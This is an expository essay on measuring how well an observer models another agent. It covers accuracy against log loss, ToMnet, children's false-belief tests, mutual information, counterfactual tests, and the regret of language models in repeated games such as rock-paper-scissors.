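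Completeness still has accuracy's other defect when it is computed from wrong guesses, because it doesn't test the model's probabilities. Fudenberg and colleagues scored the games this way, so the 97% means only that the model usually names the most common choice. Its probabilities could be far off. The 99/1 model of the 70/30 target is 100% complete if error is the share of wrong guesses and the baseline is a coin toss. If error is log loss and the baseline is the 50/50 forecast, the same model's completeness is about −850%, because its loss is much higher than the baseline's. Completeness should therefore use a strictly proper score when the aim is to test a model of a random target. Fudenberg and colleagues did something close to this when they asked people to imitate coin flips and predicted the probability that the eighth flip in a string would be heads. They scored the forecasts by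 squared error, which for two outcomes is half the Brier score, and the best of the existing theories they tested was 24% complete.

A model can also score high on completeness because it is flexible. Fudenberg and colleagues found that cumulative prospect theory, a leading theory of choice under risk, was 95% complete on how people valued 50 lotteries, but they could not tell whether it matched behaviour well or would have fitted almost any data. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a companion measure, "restrictiveness", which addresses this problem by testing how closely a model can fit invented data. Similar results have followed, and *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) lists several problems in which economic models are nearly complete, including the average rate of cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

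### Estimating the irreducible error

The irreducible error can't be observed directly, so Fudenberg and colleagues estimate it with a lookup table. The table has one row for each distinct situation and predicts the most common action, or the average response, for that situation in the training data. They then test the table on held-back data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) also makes the point that held-back data are needed to estimate both the irreducible error and the model's own error.

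The table gives a good estimate of the ceiling only if each situation comes up many times. Suppose the data contain one action of the 70/30 target for each situation. Scored on the same data, the table is always right, so the target appears perfectly predictable. Scored on fresh data, the table repeats a single sampled action, so it is right 58% of the time, like the perfect copy. With three observations per situation, the two scores are 79% and 61%, still well above and well below the true ceiling of 70%. Even with eleven observations, the score on fresh data is only about 67%. A researcher who took 58% for the ceiling would conclude that the observer who always says "left" is 250% complete.

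Fudenberg and colleagues had roughly 48 choices per game and 178 valuations per lottery, and they checked the table against another learning method. But an agent moving through a building or taking part in a conversation rarely meets the same history twice. For such data, they recommend methods that assume similar situations lead to similar behaviour, but the estimated ceiling then depends on what counts as similar.

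A deeper difficulty is that the error is irreducible only relative to what the observer can see. Imagine a target that goes left seven times, then right three times, and repeats the cycle forever. An observer that doesn't know how far along the cycle the target is sees a 70/30 target with 0.88 bits of entropy. One that keeps count can predict every move. In general, if $z$ is some further fact, then

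$$H(A \mid h, z) \le H(A \mid h)$$

where $H(A \mid h)$ is the average entropy of the target's action given $h$. Learning $z$ never makes the action harder to predict on average. Fudenberg and colleagues say as much of their lottery data. People value the same lottery differently, so a model that sees only the lottery will make errors, but one that also knew how each person had valued other lotteries might make fewer. The robot's one trip in ten may likewise have a cause, such as a noise in the corridor, that no observer in the room can hear. A belief can be a hidden cause of this kind too. An observer that arrives after the robot has left does not know where the robot last saw the object, and part of what looks like chance to this observer is the robot acting on what it saw.

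### ToMnet

ToMnet, the observer network that Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced in 2018, shows what one can learn from proper scores when the experimenter has built the targets and knows their policies. Later work on neural observers still starts from it.

ToMnet has three parts. The character net reads recordings of the target's past episodes, turns each into a list of numbers, and adds the lists up into a character embedding $e_{\text{char}}$. The mental state net reads the current episode so far, together with $e_{\text{char}}$, and produces a second list, $e_{\text{mental}}$. The prediction net receives both lists and the current state of the grid. It gives a probability for each of the target's five possible moves (up, down, left, right or stay), a probability that the target will end up consuming each object, and a map of the squares where it is likely to spend its time. Rabinowitz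 and colleagues trained all three parts together. The loss for the next move was the log loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} = -\log \hat\pi(a_t \mid x_t, e_{\text{char}}, e_{\text{mental}})$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the grid and $\hat\pi$ is the forecast. The network is trained on many targets and tested on new ones. Its weights encode what all the targets have in common and serve as a prior, while anything specific to one target has to be encoded in the embeddings.

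The simplest experiment used targets that ignored the grid altogether. Each had a fixed probability for each of the five moves, drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how lopsided they are. With $\alpha = 0.01$, nearly every target strongly prefers a single move, while with $\alpha = 3$ most targets mix their moves. For such a population, Bayes' rule gives the best possible forecast. If the observer has seen $N$ moves, $n_a$ of which were $a$, then

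$$P(a \mid \text{moves seen}) = \frac{n_a + \alpha}{N + 5\alpha}$$

After seeing one step to the left, the ideal observer assigns another a probability of 0.96 in the lopsided population and 0.25 in the mixed one. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 targets from each population, and its forecasts came close to the ideal observer's. They also computed the forecasts' Kullback-Leibler divergence from each target's true policy and found that each ToMnet predicted best on the kind of population it had trained on. A ToMnet trained on a mixture of the two populations learned to distinguish the two kinds of target.

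The comparison with Bayes' rule also shows that the best possible score depends on how much the observer has seen. After a single move, even the ideal observer doesn't know the target's policy, so its divergence is above zero. An observer's log loss therefore has three components: the target's entropy, the error from having seen so little, and any error the observer adds by reasoning badly. Better reasoning can reduce only the last. Rabinowitz and colleagues thought the result unsurprising, since neural networks can generally learn this kind of inference. Their observer could score nearly optimally even though they left out the mental state net for this experiment and the targets had no beliefs or goals for it to represent.

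Rabinowitz and colleagues next applied ToMnet to planners that took the best route to their favourite of four objects. ToMnet learned to predict which object a planner would go for, often after little observation. In one plot, they report the average probability that the network gave to the move the planner took. That measure isn't proper, for the same reason that accuracy isn't proper when the answer is sampled. The planners chose at random between equally good moves, so a forecast that gave one of two tied moves a probability of 1 would have scored as well as the true 50/50 forecast.

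The targets in the remaining experiments were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Some were blind, some saw a small window of the grid but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. On targets it had not met before, ToMnet's log loss for the next move was 1.12 without either embedding, 0.86 with the character net alone, 0.98 with the mental state net alone, and 0.73 with both. When Rabinowitz and colleagues gave it embeddings that belonged to other targets, the loss rose to 2.02. Assigning equal probabilities to the five moves would give 1.61, if the logarithms are natural, so confident forecasts based on the wrong target were worse than uniform guesses. These losses show that both embeddings carry useful information about the target, but we can't tell from them how much of the remaining 0.73 ToMnet could have avoided, because that depends on the targets' entropy.

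### False beliefs in the grid

To test for false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues made the targets visit a "subgoal" square before going to their preferred object. When a target stepped on the subgoal, there was a one-in-ten chance that the four other objects would instantly change places. A target with a five-by-five window could see the swap only if it happened within two squares. Otherwise it acted, at least for the next step, as if nothing had moved.

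They then staged a version of the Sally-Anne test. A target saw its preferred object, walked away to the subgoal, and might or might not be close enough to see the swap. ToMnet saw the whole grid. Instead of marking predictions right or wrong, Rabinowitz and colleagues measured how much a swap changed the probability that the target would turn back, and compared this with the change that ToMnet predicted. When the target could see the swap, its probability of turning back fell sharply, and when it couldn't, its policy stayed the same. ToMnet predicted this pattern. In a wider test on randomly generated mazes, it drew the boundary of the target's vision less sharply than it should have, and gave some weight to swaps that were out of sight. The pattern also appeared in a ToMnet whose training had included no swaps, so the network can't simply have memorised how targets behave after one. (Whether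 such a pass requires any representation of belief is a separate matter.)

ToMnet needed labels to learn to predict what a target believed, so Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the targets to report, at every step, the probability that each object was on each of the 121 squares or absent. They then trained ToMnet to predict these reports from the target's visible behaviour. Its predictions captured the main differences between targets: those with narrower vision were more likely to keep an outdated belief about an object's location. But Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that the reports had no causal effect on the targets' actions, since both came from the same internal activity. A network that predicts the reports well has learned something about the target's information, but mentalizing requires using that to explain the target's actions, which the network may not do. Cuzzolin's doubt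 about training on true mental states applies here too.

### After ToMnet

Later researchers mostly added labels or made the internal parts easier to interpret. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. It includes versions with changing character traits and networks trained on explicit belief and intention labels. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* is part of the same work and scores its intention forecasts by log loss. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) trains a network only on questions about what someone believes, then tests it on what one person believes about another's belief.

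Doering and colleagues' own network predicts which of 24 places a simulated pedestrian is walking to. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and a list of places it believes are closed, though all are open. The network is trained on labels to estimate these preferences and beliefs, and it predicts the destination from its estimates and the path so far. When a pedestrian was halfway along its route, the network predicted the right destination 36.3% of the time. For comparison, Doering and colleagues built a Bayesian observer that used the pedestrians' actual method of choosing routes, and treated its accuracy as an approximate upper bound. The observer scored 34.8%. A learned network can exceed this approximate bound because the observer has to estimate each pedestrian's preferences from a few past trips. When the whole route was visible, the network scored 55.6% and the observer scored 93.1%.

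Their belief results also show the weakness of accuracy. The network was right about 76.1% of the entries in the pedestrians' belief lists. But no pedestrian believed that more than five of the 24 places were closed, so an observer that always answered "open" would be right at least 79% of the time. Doering and colleagues recognise that the open places dominate this figure, and prefer the F1 score, which combines the share of reported closures that pedestrians really believed in with the share of believed closures that the network found. The network's F1 score was 33.3%, against zero for always answering "open", so it had learned something about false beliefs, though not much. Its training loss weighted errors on open and closed entries differently, which helps a network find rare cases but means the loss is no longer proper for the stated probabilities.

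Doering and colleagues trained a version of their network without the belief estimates, and its accuracy at naming destinations was within one percentage point of the full network's. Removing the preferences instead lowered accuracy considerably.

### Targets that watch back

All these targets ignored the observer, but an opponent in a game may be modelling the observer too. The observer's prediction can then change the probabilities it is trying to predict. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, proved that in some games this makes every learning method fail.

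Their example is a version of matching pennies. Each day A and B both choose heads or tails. If the coins match, B buys A a treat, and if not, A buys one for B. Depending on the coins, the treat is an ice cream, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat. Suppose A becomes confident that B will play tails, and so plays tails for certain. If B predicts well, she expects this and plays heads, so A's prediction was wrong. For both players to predict each other correctly, at least one of them has to randomise.

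But a perfectly rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value to her. If B, after the days so far, gives A a 12.7% chance of playing heads, B will randomise only if her liking for the four treats makes heads and tails equally good at exactly that probability. Her tastes were fixed before play began and could have taken any value in a continuous range, while only finitely many predictions are possible on a given day, so the chance of an exact balance is zero. This argument covers players who care only about today's treat. Most of Foster and Young's proof extends it to players who plan ahead.

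The theorem concerns two-player games of pure conflict in which every equilibrium gives each action some probability. Each player's payoffs include small random amounts, drawn once and known only to that player. If both players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's actions, then with probability one at least one of them never learns to predict the other. Learning to predict means that the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the opponent's actual probabilities shrinks to zero. The failure is therefore separate from the accuracy ceiling, and would show up as a Brier score that stays above its irreducible part however long the game lasts.

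Foster and Young's conclusion is narrower than their title suggests. Their proof applies only to players who optimise exactly, so it doesn't cover a player who randomises a little even when she prefers heads. Kalai and Lehrer had earlier proved that rational players do learn to predict each other if each starts by giving some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is using. But in games like this one, it is hard to find a plausible set of starting beliefs that meets this condition. Foster and Young also note that a bystander may still see regularities, since under some learning rules the players' long-run frequencies settle at the equilibrium even though neither player can forecast the next move. A good score on recorded games is therefore weak evidence that an observer would predict the same opponent after joining the game as a player.

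### Equal forecasts, equal scores

A proper score depends only on the forecast and on what the target does. If the tracking observer gives its box a probability of 0.9, it loses 0.47 bits a trip on average, whether it attributes a belief to the robot or follows a behaviour rule. This loss equals the robot's entropy, so neither version can score better, and no score computed from these forecasts can distinguish them.

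## When a flawed model is still a model

An observer may predict another agent's behaviour badly because its model of that agent is false or because it has no model. An accuracy threshold cannot distinguish these two cases. A false model is still a model, just as Ptolemy's astronomy was a theory of the planets even though it put the Earth at the centre.

Suppose the reality observer's theory is that the robot in the two-box room always goes to the box that holds the object. If every trip has an unseen move, the reality observer scores 10% and the coin-tosser 50%. Under any accuracy threshold between those figures, the coin-tosser counts as modelling the robot and the reality observer does not. Yet the coin-tosser's guesses have nothing to do with the robot, whereas reversing the reality observer's answers would make them 90% accurate.

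### Children who are nearly always wrong

Young children score like the reality observer. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies of false-belief tests, nearly all with two possible answers. At 30 months, children were wrong more than 80% of the time. They stayed significantly below chance until about 41 months, reached 50% correct at about 44 months, and were significantly above chance from 48 months. The three-year-olds in *White matter maturation is associated with the emergence of Theory of Mind* scored 8% on average.

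According to Wellman and colleagues, random answers may mean that children are confused or have few systematic ideas about the question, whereas answers well below chance show a systematic error. If a three-year-old who scored 8% began choosing between the two answers at random, her score would rise to about 50% even though she understood Sally no better.

The 50% average at 44 months is harder to interpret because it could come from children who all guess, or from a group in which half are always right and half are always wrong. Only repeated answers from the same child could distinguish these two cases.

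A very low score doesn't prove that a child has a false theory, either. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021), in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, blame low scores on the "curse of knowledge", the tendency for one's own knowledge to bias judgments of what a less informed person thinks. This bias could lead a child with a sound theory of belief to name the marble's real location. Wellman and colleagues found that young children did just as badly when asked about their own earlier false beliefs. This fits a false theory of belief in general, but the curse of knowledge could also explain it.

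### Five ways to be wrong

Accuracy and proper scores penalise different flaws to different degrees. In this table, the reality observer assigns a probability of 0.9 to the box it names, and the coin-tosser assigns 0.5 to each box.

| Flaw | Example | Accuracy | Log loss per action (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no model | the coin-tosser | 50% | 1.00 |
| wrong everywhere in the same way | the reality observer, with an unseen move on every trip | 10% | 3.00 |
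| right only in some situations | the reality observer, with an unseen move on half the trips | 50% | 1.74 |
| right about the group, not the individual | a 70/30 forecast for every robot, when 70% of robots always go left and 30% always go right | 70% | 0.88 |
| right about the goal, not the path | a robot that reaches the predicted box by another route | 0% of moves, 100% of destinations | infinite, if the observer was certain of the route |
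| overconfident | a 99/1 forecast for the 70/30 target | 70% | 2.00 |

Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, uses the term "reliable misrepresentation" for getting things wrong in the same way all the time. She compares it to a test that gives a person the same result at every sitting but doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure. Accuracy places the reality observer below the coin-tosser because of this flaw, and log loss places it even further below. That is reasonable for a measure of correctness, since anyone betting on what the robot will do would do better by tossing a coin than by following the reality observer.

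Many useful models are right only in some situations. Butterfill (2022), in *The Myth of Mindreading*, gives the example of people who can follow objects launched horizontally but struggle with objects launched vertically. From this, a researcher might conclude that these people rely on an impetus theory of motion, according to which a moving object carries a force that keeps it going. The theory is false, but it works well enough for many everyday purposes.

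The forecast that is right only about the group loses 0.88 bits, the same as the true forecast for a single robot that goes left 70% of the time at random. An observer that has never seen a robot cannot do better. But after watching one trip, it could predict all of that robot's other trips perfectly, so the same forecast would then be a serious mistake.

An observer can be wrong about a robot's path but right about its destination. Suppose the robot's box is three squares to the right and three squares up, and the robot goes right first after the observer predicted that it would go up first. All six predicted moves are wrong. An observer that knew only the goal could instead assign equal probability to the two moves whenever both led towards the box. It would lose one bit on each of the first three moves and nothing on the rest. Log loss therefore distinguishes an observer that is unsure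 of the path from one that is sure of the wrong path, but neither observer gets credit for the goal unless the experimenter also scores destinations.

### Grading the score and measuring it from chance

The simplest fix is to drop the arbitrary threshold and report a degree of modelling, as Riemer and colleagues do with their literal loss. But this does not change the ranking, so the reality observer still models the robot to degree 0.1 and the coin-tosser to degree 0.5.

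Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the ranking either. If the coin-tosser is the baseline, it has a skill of 0 and the reality observer has a skill of −0.8. But an observer can't stay that far below chance unless its answers are related to the robot's choices, so one could ignore the sign and measure the distance from chance in either direction. The reality observer and the tracking observer would then both get 0.8.

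This works for two boxes but not in general. With ten boxes, chance is 10%, and an observer that always named the box next to the robot's choice would score 0%, only 10 points below chance, even though its mistakes were regular. Errors can also be offset by correct predictions. With two boxes, if someone moves the object on half the trips, the reality observer is right half the time, and its distance from chance is zero.

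### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much one learns about the target's action $A$ from the observer's prediction $\hat A$:

$$I(\hat A;A)=\sum_{\hat a,a}p(\hat a,a)\log_2\frac{p(\hat a,a)}{p(\hat a)\,p(a)}$$

It is zero if the two are independent, as they are for the coin-tosser. If the robot goes to each box equally often, its choice has one bit of entropy. A prediction that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits of that uncertainty, and so does a prediction that is wrong 90% of the time:

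$$I = 1 - \big[-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1\big] \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

The reality observer and the tracking observer therefore tie at 0.53 bits when someone moves the object on every trip, and the coin-tosser scores lowest. Mutual information also works for the ten boxes, because any regular relation between predictions and actions raises it.

Mendelovici's work offers a reason to count the tie as a merit. She imagines that nothing really has a colour and that people are always wrong to see their cars as red. They could still find their cars by looking for red. Likewise, if nothing were really sweet or bitter, an animal could still tell sugary food from toxic food by mistakenly experiencing one as sweet and the other as bitter.

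An observer that acts directly on its predictions gets no such benefit. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) describes a target that alternates between left and right, starting with left. The observer's task is to choose the same action as the target once. In one version, the observer considers two hypotheses: that the target always plays right, or that it repeats left, right, right. Each is correct only about half the time, but both predict right on the second move, so the observer completes the task then. In another version, the observer's only hypothesis is that the target alternates starting with right, so it always chooses the opposite of the target's action and never completes the task.

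Over a long run, each of the two half-right hypotheses has zero mutual information with the target's moves, while the hypothesis that is always wrong has the maximum of one bit. An observer can therefore succeed with uninformative predictions and fail with fully informative ones. The always-wrong predictions are useful only to someone who knows to reverse them, and the failing observer doesn't know this. Mutual information gives an always-wrong hypothesis the same score as an always-right one, which is a fault when the question is whether an observer has a correct model. The equal score is a merit only for the weaker question of whether the observer's predictions depend on anything connected with the target.

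Even for that question, mutual information is an imperfect measure. No observer's predictions can share information with the choice of a robot that always goes left, because that choice has no entropy. The measure also depends on the test distribution. The reality observer's 0.53 bits fall to zero if someone moves the object on half the trips, because the observer is then wrong as often as it is right. Calculating the information separately for trips with and without a move restores the 0.53 bits, but an experimenter has to know to separate the trips this way.

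A weight sensor under the left box would score the same as the reality observer. If someone moves the object on every trip, the sensor's reading also provides 0.53 bits of information about where the robot will go, yet nobody would say the sensor has a theory of the robot.

### Changing the target or its circumstances

A correlation can also be an accident of the test. For example, people might put the object in the left box on odd dates and in the right box on even ones. If nobody moves it afterwards, an observer that looks only at a calendar will predict the robot's choice correctly 90% of the time. Riemer and colleagues allow for such cases, noting that a predictor can be as precise as possible by relying on a variable perfectly correlated with the ones the target considers. But if someone puts the object in the left box on an even date, the robot will probably go left, while the calendar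 observer will still predict that it will go right.

Counterfactual sensitivity is the criterion that a prediction should change as the target's behaviour does when the target's policy or circumstances change. Butterfill similarly defines a process as tracking something if how the process unfolds depends non-accidentally, perhaps within limits, on whether that thing is present.

Three changes give different results for the observers in the two-box room:

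| Change | Robot's likeliest choice | Reality observer | Tracking observer | Coin-tosser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the object goes into the other box while the robot watches | switches | switches | switches | no response |
| someone moves the object after the robot has left | stays the same | switches | stays the same | no response |
| an engineer reprograms the robot to avoid the box where it last saw the object | switches | no response | no response | no response |

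The tracking observer matches the robot on two changes out of three. The reality observer and the coin-tosser each match it on one. The coin-tosser correctly doesn't respond to the unseen move, but only because it doesn't respond to any change. Simply counting matches therefore gives the reality observer and the coin-tosser the same score, which brings the hard case back.

It helps to count missed changes and false alarms separately. The robot responds to the first and third changes, and the coin-tosser responds to neither. The reality observer responds to one of them, so its predictions depend on something that affects the robot. Its response to the unseen move is a false alarm, which shows that its model is wrong. An observer could therefore be said to have a model if its predictions respond systematically to at least some changes that matter to the target, and a correct model if they respond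 to all of those changes, in the right direction, and to no others.

Of the four repairs, this one best distinguishes a wrong model from no model. It requires an experimenter who can intervene, and the result depends on which changes the experimenter tries. The tracking observer looked perfect until someone reprogrammed the robot. But the weight sensor also passes, because it responds to the first two changes just as the reality observer does.

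### A wrong model of what?

The reality observer and the sensor both respond to where the object is. The observer can be described either as having a false model of the robot, or as having a correct model of the object's location and no model of the robot. Butterfill argues that tracking something doesn't require a model of it. For example, a person might track toxicity with a model of the world that includes only odours.

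Philosophers have long faced the same problem with mental representation, because a theory of what a mental state is about has to allow for the state being wrong. In *Representations, targets, and attitudes*, Cummins separates what a representation is aimed at from its content, so an error is a mismatch between the two. On this account, the reality observer is wrong about the robot only if its prediction is aimed at the robot and has a content of its own. Philosophers have tried to explain what connects a representation to the thing it is about by looking at the representation's causes, its use and its errors.

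One answer is that a model is about whatever caused it. If the reality observer formed its theory by watching this robot, it models this robot. But any state has many causes, and a state that was about all of them could never be wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that a state is about the cause on which all its other causal links depend. A distant horse can make someone think "cow" only because cows cause that thought, but cows would cause it even if horses didn't.

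Mendelovici argues that Fodor's causal theory of content handles occasional mistakes much better than constant ones. If a state is always wrong, its strongest causal link is with something other than what it represents, and the theory tends to count that other thing as its content. The reality observer's prediction has its strongest causal link with the object's location, so a causal theory may count its error about the robot as a truth about the object.

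Another answer, held by several philosophers, is that what a scientific model represents depends partly on its users' intentions and purposes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Scientific Representation*). *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies a related idea to monkeys' alarm calls, whose content depends on how the monkeys that hear them behave. On this view, the reality observer models the robot because someone uses its answers to anticipate the robot's behaviour, but nobody uses the sensor that way.

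The trouble is that people can use almost anything. Using a coin to predict the robot doesn't make the coin a model of it. Theories that appeal to biological usefulness also have trouble with Mendelovici's example of sugary food. If a state represents whatever made it useful to the animal's ancestors, then the experience of sweetness correctly represents sugar, and the theory rules out a useful but constant error. Mendelovici has argued elsewhere that such errors exist, but her objection requires only that they be possible, because a theory of representation shouldn't exclude them in advance.

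A third answer uses the errors to identify the model. Butterfill describes a model as the way the world would have to be for the tracking to contain no errors. The reality observer would make no systematic errors in a world where robots always knew where the object was, so the content of its model is that robots always know this. A coin-tosser's errors don't correspond to any such world.

Developmental psychologists use errors in this way to test a rival explanation of children's success. The "perceptual access" account holds that four-year-olds don't yet reason about beliefs. Instead, they assume that someone who can't see an object doesn't know where it is, and that someone who doesn't know will get it wrong. In the two-box room, an observer with this theory would always name the empty box, because the robot comes back to closed boxes. It would be right 90% of the time after an unseen move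 and 10% of the time otherwise. If the object always moved during a test, an observer with this false theory would therefore score the same as the tracking observer.

Pesch, Semenov and Carlson (2020), in *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*, explain how adding a third box can show whether a child is reasoning about Sally's belief or expects only that she will be wrong. A child who reasons about beliefs should still choose the box where Sally left her marble, while a child who expects only an error has two empty boxes to choose from. In an earlier study they describe, five-year-olds failed 65% of the time with three options and 36% with two, but children in a replication did well on both versions. In their own study, Pesch and colleagues linked some of the difficulty to working memory, which an extra option may strain.

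Children who have begun to pass false-belief tests often fail when Sally watches the object being moved, leaves, and comes back. The perceptual-access account also explains these failures, but Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested 165 children aged four to seven and found that the failures disappeared in modified tasks, including some where the account still predicted them. They conclude that the question was so easy that it confused the children, who looked for a catch. A pattern of errors may therefore reflect the question or the child's memory instead of the child's theory.

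An observer's response to its own errors can be better evidence. *Representation and rationality* treats the ability to detect errors as evidence of what a representation's content is. Albrecht and Stone describe agents that do something like this by comparing the action probabilities a model predicts with how often the target has recently taken each action, and rejecting the model if the two differ too much. Such an agent judges its predictions against the target's behaviour, which is a good reason to say that the predictions are about the target. Only shifting belief between models is less demanding. Albrecht and Stone warn that an observer doing this can put all its probability on a model that is almost arbitrarily wrong, because Bayes' rule compares only the models it is given.

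An observer that never revises its theory could still have one, so error detection can't be a requirement. A more modest position requires both use and counterfactual sensitivity. The use of a prediction determines which target it concerns, and the way it varies with circumstances determines what it implies about that target. The coin is then not a model of the robot because its results don't respond to anything relevant, and the sensor is not one because nobody uses it to anticipate the robot. The reality observer has a wrong model of the robot. If someone started using the sensor to predict the robot, the person and the sensor together would have the same wrong model. A drawback of this position is that an engineer who examined only the sensor could not tell whether it was part of a model of the robot.

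## Predicting another agent and acting on the prediction

An observer that has to meet the robot at its box can predict the right box and still fail by waiting at the wrong one. Riemer and colleagues argue that most theory-of-mind tests for language models miss this failure because the model only has to answer questions about someone's behaviour, not act on the answers. They see no reason to assume that a language model's predictions guide its actions, as testers usually assume of people. They define functional theory of mind as the ability to adapt to a particular target, and measure it by regret, the reward an observer loses compared with the best possible response to that target.

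### Regret

Over $T$ steps from a given starting state, regret is

$$\Delta_{\text{functional}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*} - r_t\right)$$

where $r_t$ is the observer's reward at step $t$ and $r_t^{*}$ is the reward that the best policy against this target would have earned. Suppose an observer in the two-box room gets one point for waiting at the box the robot chooses. The best it can do is wait where the robot last saw the object, which earns 0.9 points a trip on average. An observer that does this has zero expected regret, although it misses the robot one time in ten. Regret therefore leaves out the irreducible error, as completeness does. But if an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, every way of playing against it has zero expected regret, so the score can't show who has understood the opponent.

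To find out whether a poor result comes from bad predictions, Riemer and colleagues also calculate the regret of an imaginary player who always makes the best reply to the observer's predictions. If this player would do well and the observer does badly, the observer made good predictions but didn't act on them.

They also measure how much a task rewards adapting to the target. They draw two targets at random, find the best policy against one, and calculate its regret per step against the other. If each target always plays a single move of rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the best policy against a target that plays rock is to play paper. Its regret is 0 if the other target also plays rock, 1 if the other plays paper, because it ties instead of winning, and 2 if the other plays scissors, because it loses instead of winning. The average regret is 1.0.

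### A hundred rounds against one move

Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds against targets of this kind, and used a separate prompt to have each model predict the target's moves. For comparison, they built a simple tabular learner that uses its rewards to learn how good each of its moves is after each possible previous round. It predicts the target's moves from a separate count of the target's past moves.

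| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round of a player who trusts them | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| tabular learner | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |

Llama-2 70B, a language model from Meta, predicted nearly every move and still lost 0.97 points a round. Random play would have lost 1.0. (The third column adds nothing to the second in this game. A wrong prediction costs the trusting player one or two points, so the column is 1.5 times the error rate.)

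The equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to play the three moves equally often, since no opponent can exploit it. That is a reason to use it against an unknown opponent, but hardly against one that has played rock fifty times in a row. Riemer and colleagues accept that equilibrium play may be ideal when every player is a capable AI system, but argue that language models mostly deal with people and programs that play suboptimally, and that a player that ignores this earns less reward.

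To test whether the models had failed to make a prediction before moving, Riemer and colleagues used "social prompting", in which the model first predicts the target's move and then reads its own prediction before choosing. When Mixtral had to answer in a question-and-answer format, this reduced its regret only from 0.881 to 0.643, even though the predictions it read were right 92% of the time. Riemer and colleagues then told a newer model, Llama-3 70B, the target's actual next move. It still lost 0.238 points a round, or 0.153 when the prompt stressed maximising reward, so bad predictions can't explain these losses. The tabular learner lost less without knowing the next move or the payoffs. The researchers suspect that Llama-3 has trouble reasoning over long prompts, and removing the payoff table from the prompt reduced its loss to 0.103.

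They found similar gaps in two other repeated games. In the battle of the sexes, both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Mixtral predicted 97.3% of a fixed target's moves but lost 2.06 points a round, while a player who acted on its predictions would have lost 0.22. In the prisoner's dilemma, it predicted 97.8% of moves and lost 0.95 points a round.

The prisoner's dilemma result is weaker evidence than it looks. Defecting earns more than cooperating whichever move a fixed target repeats, so always defecting is the best policy against every such target. By Riemer and colleagues' own measure, a player that does this has zero regret without looking at the target, so the task doesn't reward adaptation. A model that cooperates may also have learned in training to favour cooperation. That bias can't explain the rock-paper-scissors result, because players can't cooperate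 in that game.

### Stronger models, adaptive opponents

The models in the table date from 2023. Riemer and colleagues also tested a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It lost only 0.074 points a round to single-move targets in rock-paper-scissors, slightly less than the tabular learner. But it lost 0.906 points a round to a target that reacted to its moves in the style of tit-for-tat, compared with 0.224 for the tabular learner.

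Frontier models have since done much better. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, 2026) had four models play 300-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs that a player could exploit by tracking their patterns. Some programs followed a fixed rule on 90% of rounds, while others looked for patterns in the player's moves and countered them. The strongest models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, won more often than 411 people had in an earlier experiment, and beat more complex programs. Llama-2's failure against a single repeated move is therefore not a general limit of language models.

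*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in two games. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponents were programs that reasoned to different depths about the player. GPT-5 outscored people against all of them, and it was the only player in the comparison whose score rose as the opponents became more sophisticated. In the inspection game, an employee chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. As the employee, GPT-5 earned about as much as people did against a program that adapted to the employee's behaviour.

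Sohail and colleagues also asked some older models to predict the employer's choice before making their own. This raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were significantly worse than chance. Models and people that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more. Without the prompt, DeepSeek's model worked in only 1.4% of rounds, which makes an employee easy to catch. The prompt may therefore have helped Gemini by making it less predictable to the employer, rather than by improving its knowledge of the employer.

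### Knowing what Mary knows

An observer can also fail before it has to act, by correctly stating what a target knows but not predicting what the target will do. *Applying theory of mind* (Gu, 2024) describes SimpleToM, a collection of very short stories with three questions each. In one story, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, but the crisps inside are mouldy. A model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

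Most models in the comparison answered the awareness question reliably. But GPT-4o predicted the right behaviour in only 49.5% of stories and judged behaviour correctly in only 15.3%. A score that far below 50% on a two-way question suggests a systematic error, as it does with three-year-olds on the false-belief test. GPT-4o seems to have judged Mary as though she knew about the mould, even though it could have reported that she didn't. o1-preview scored only 59.5% on the judgment questions, even though it reasoned for an average of 605 tokens (words or parts of words) on each one.

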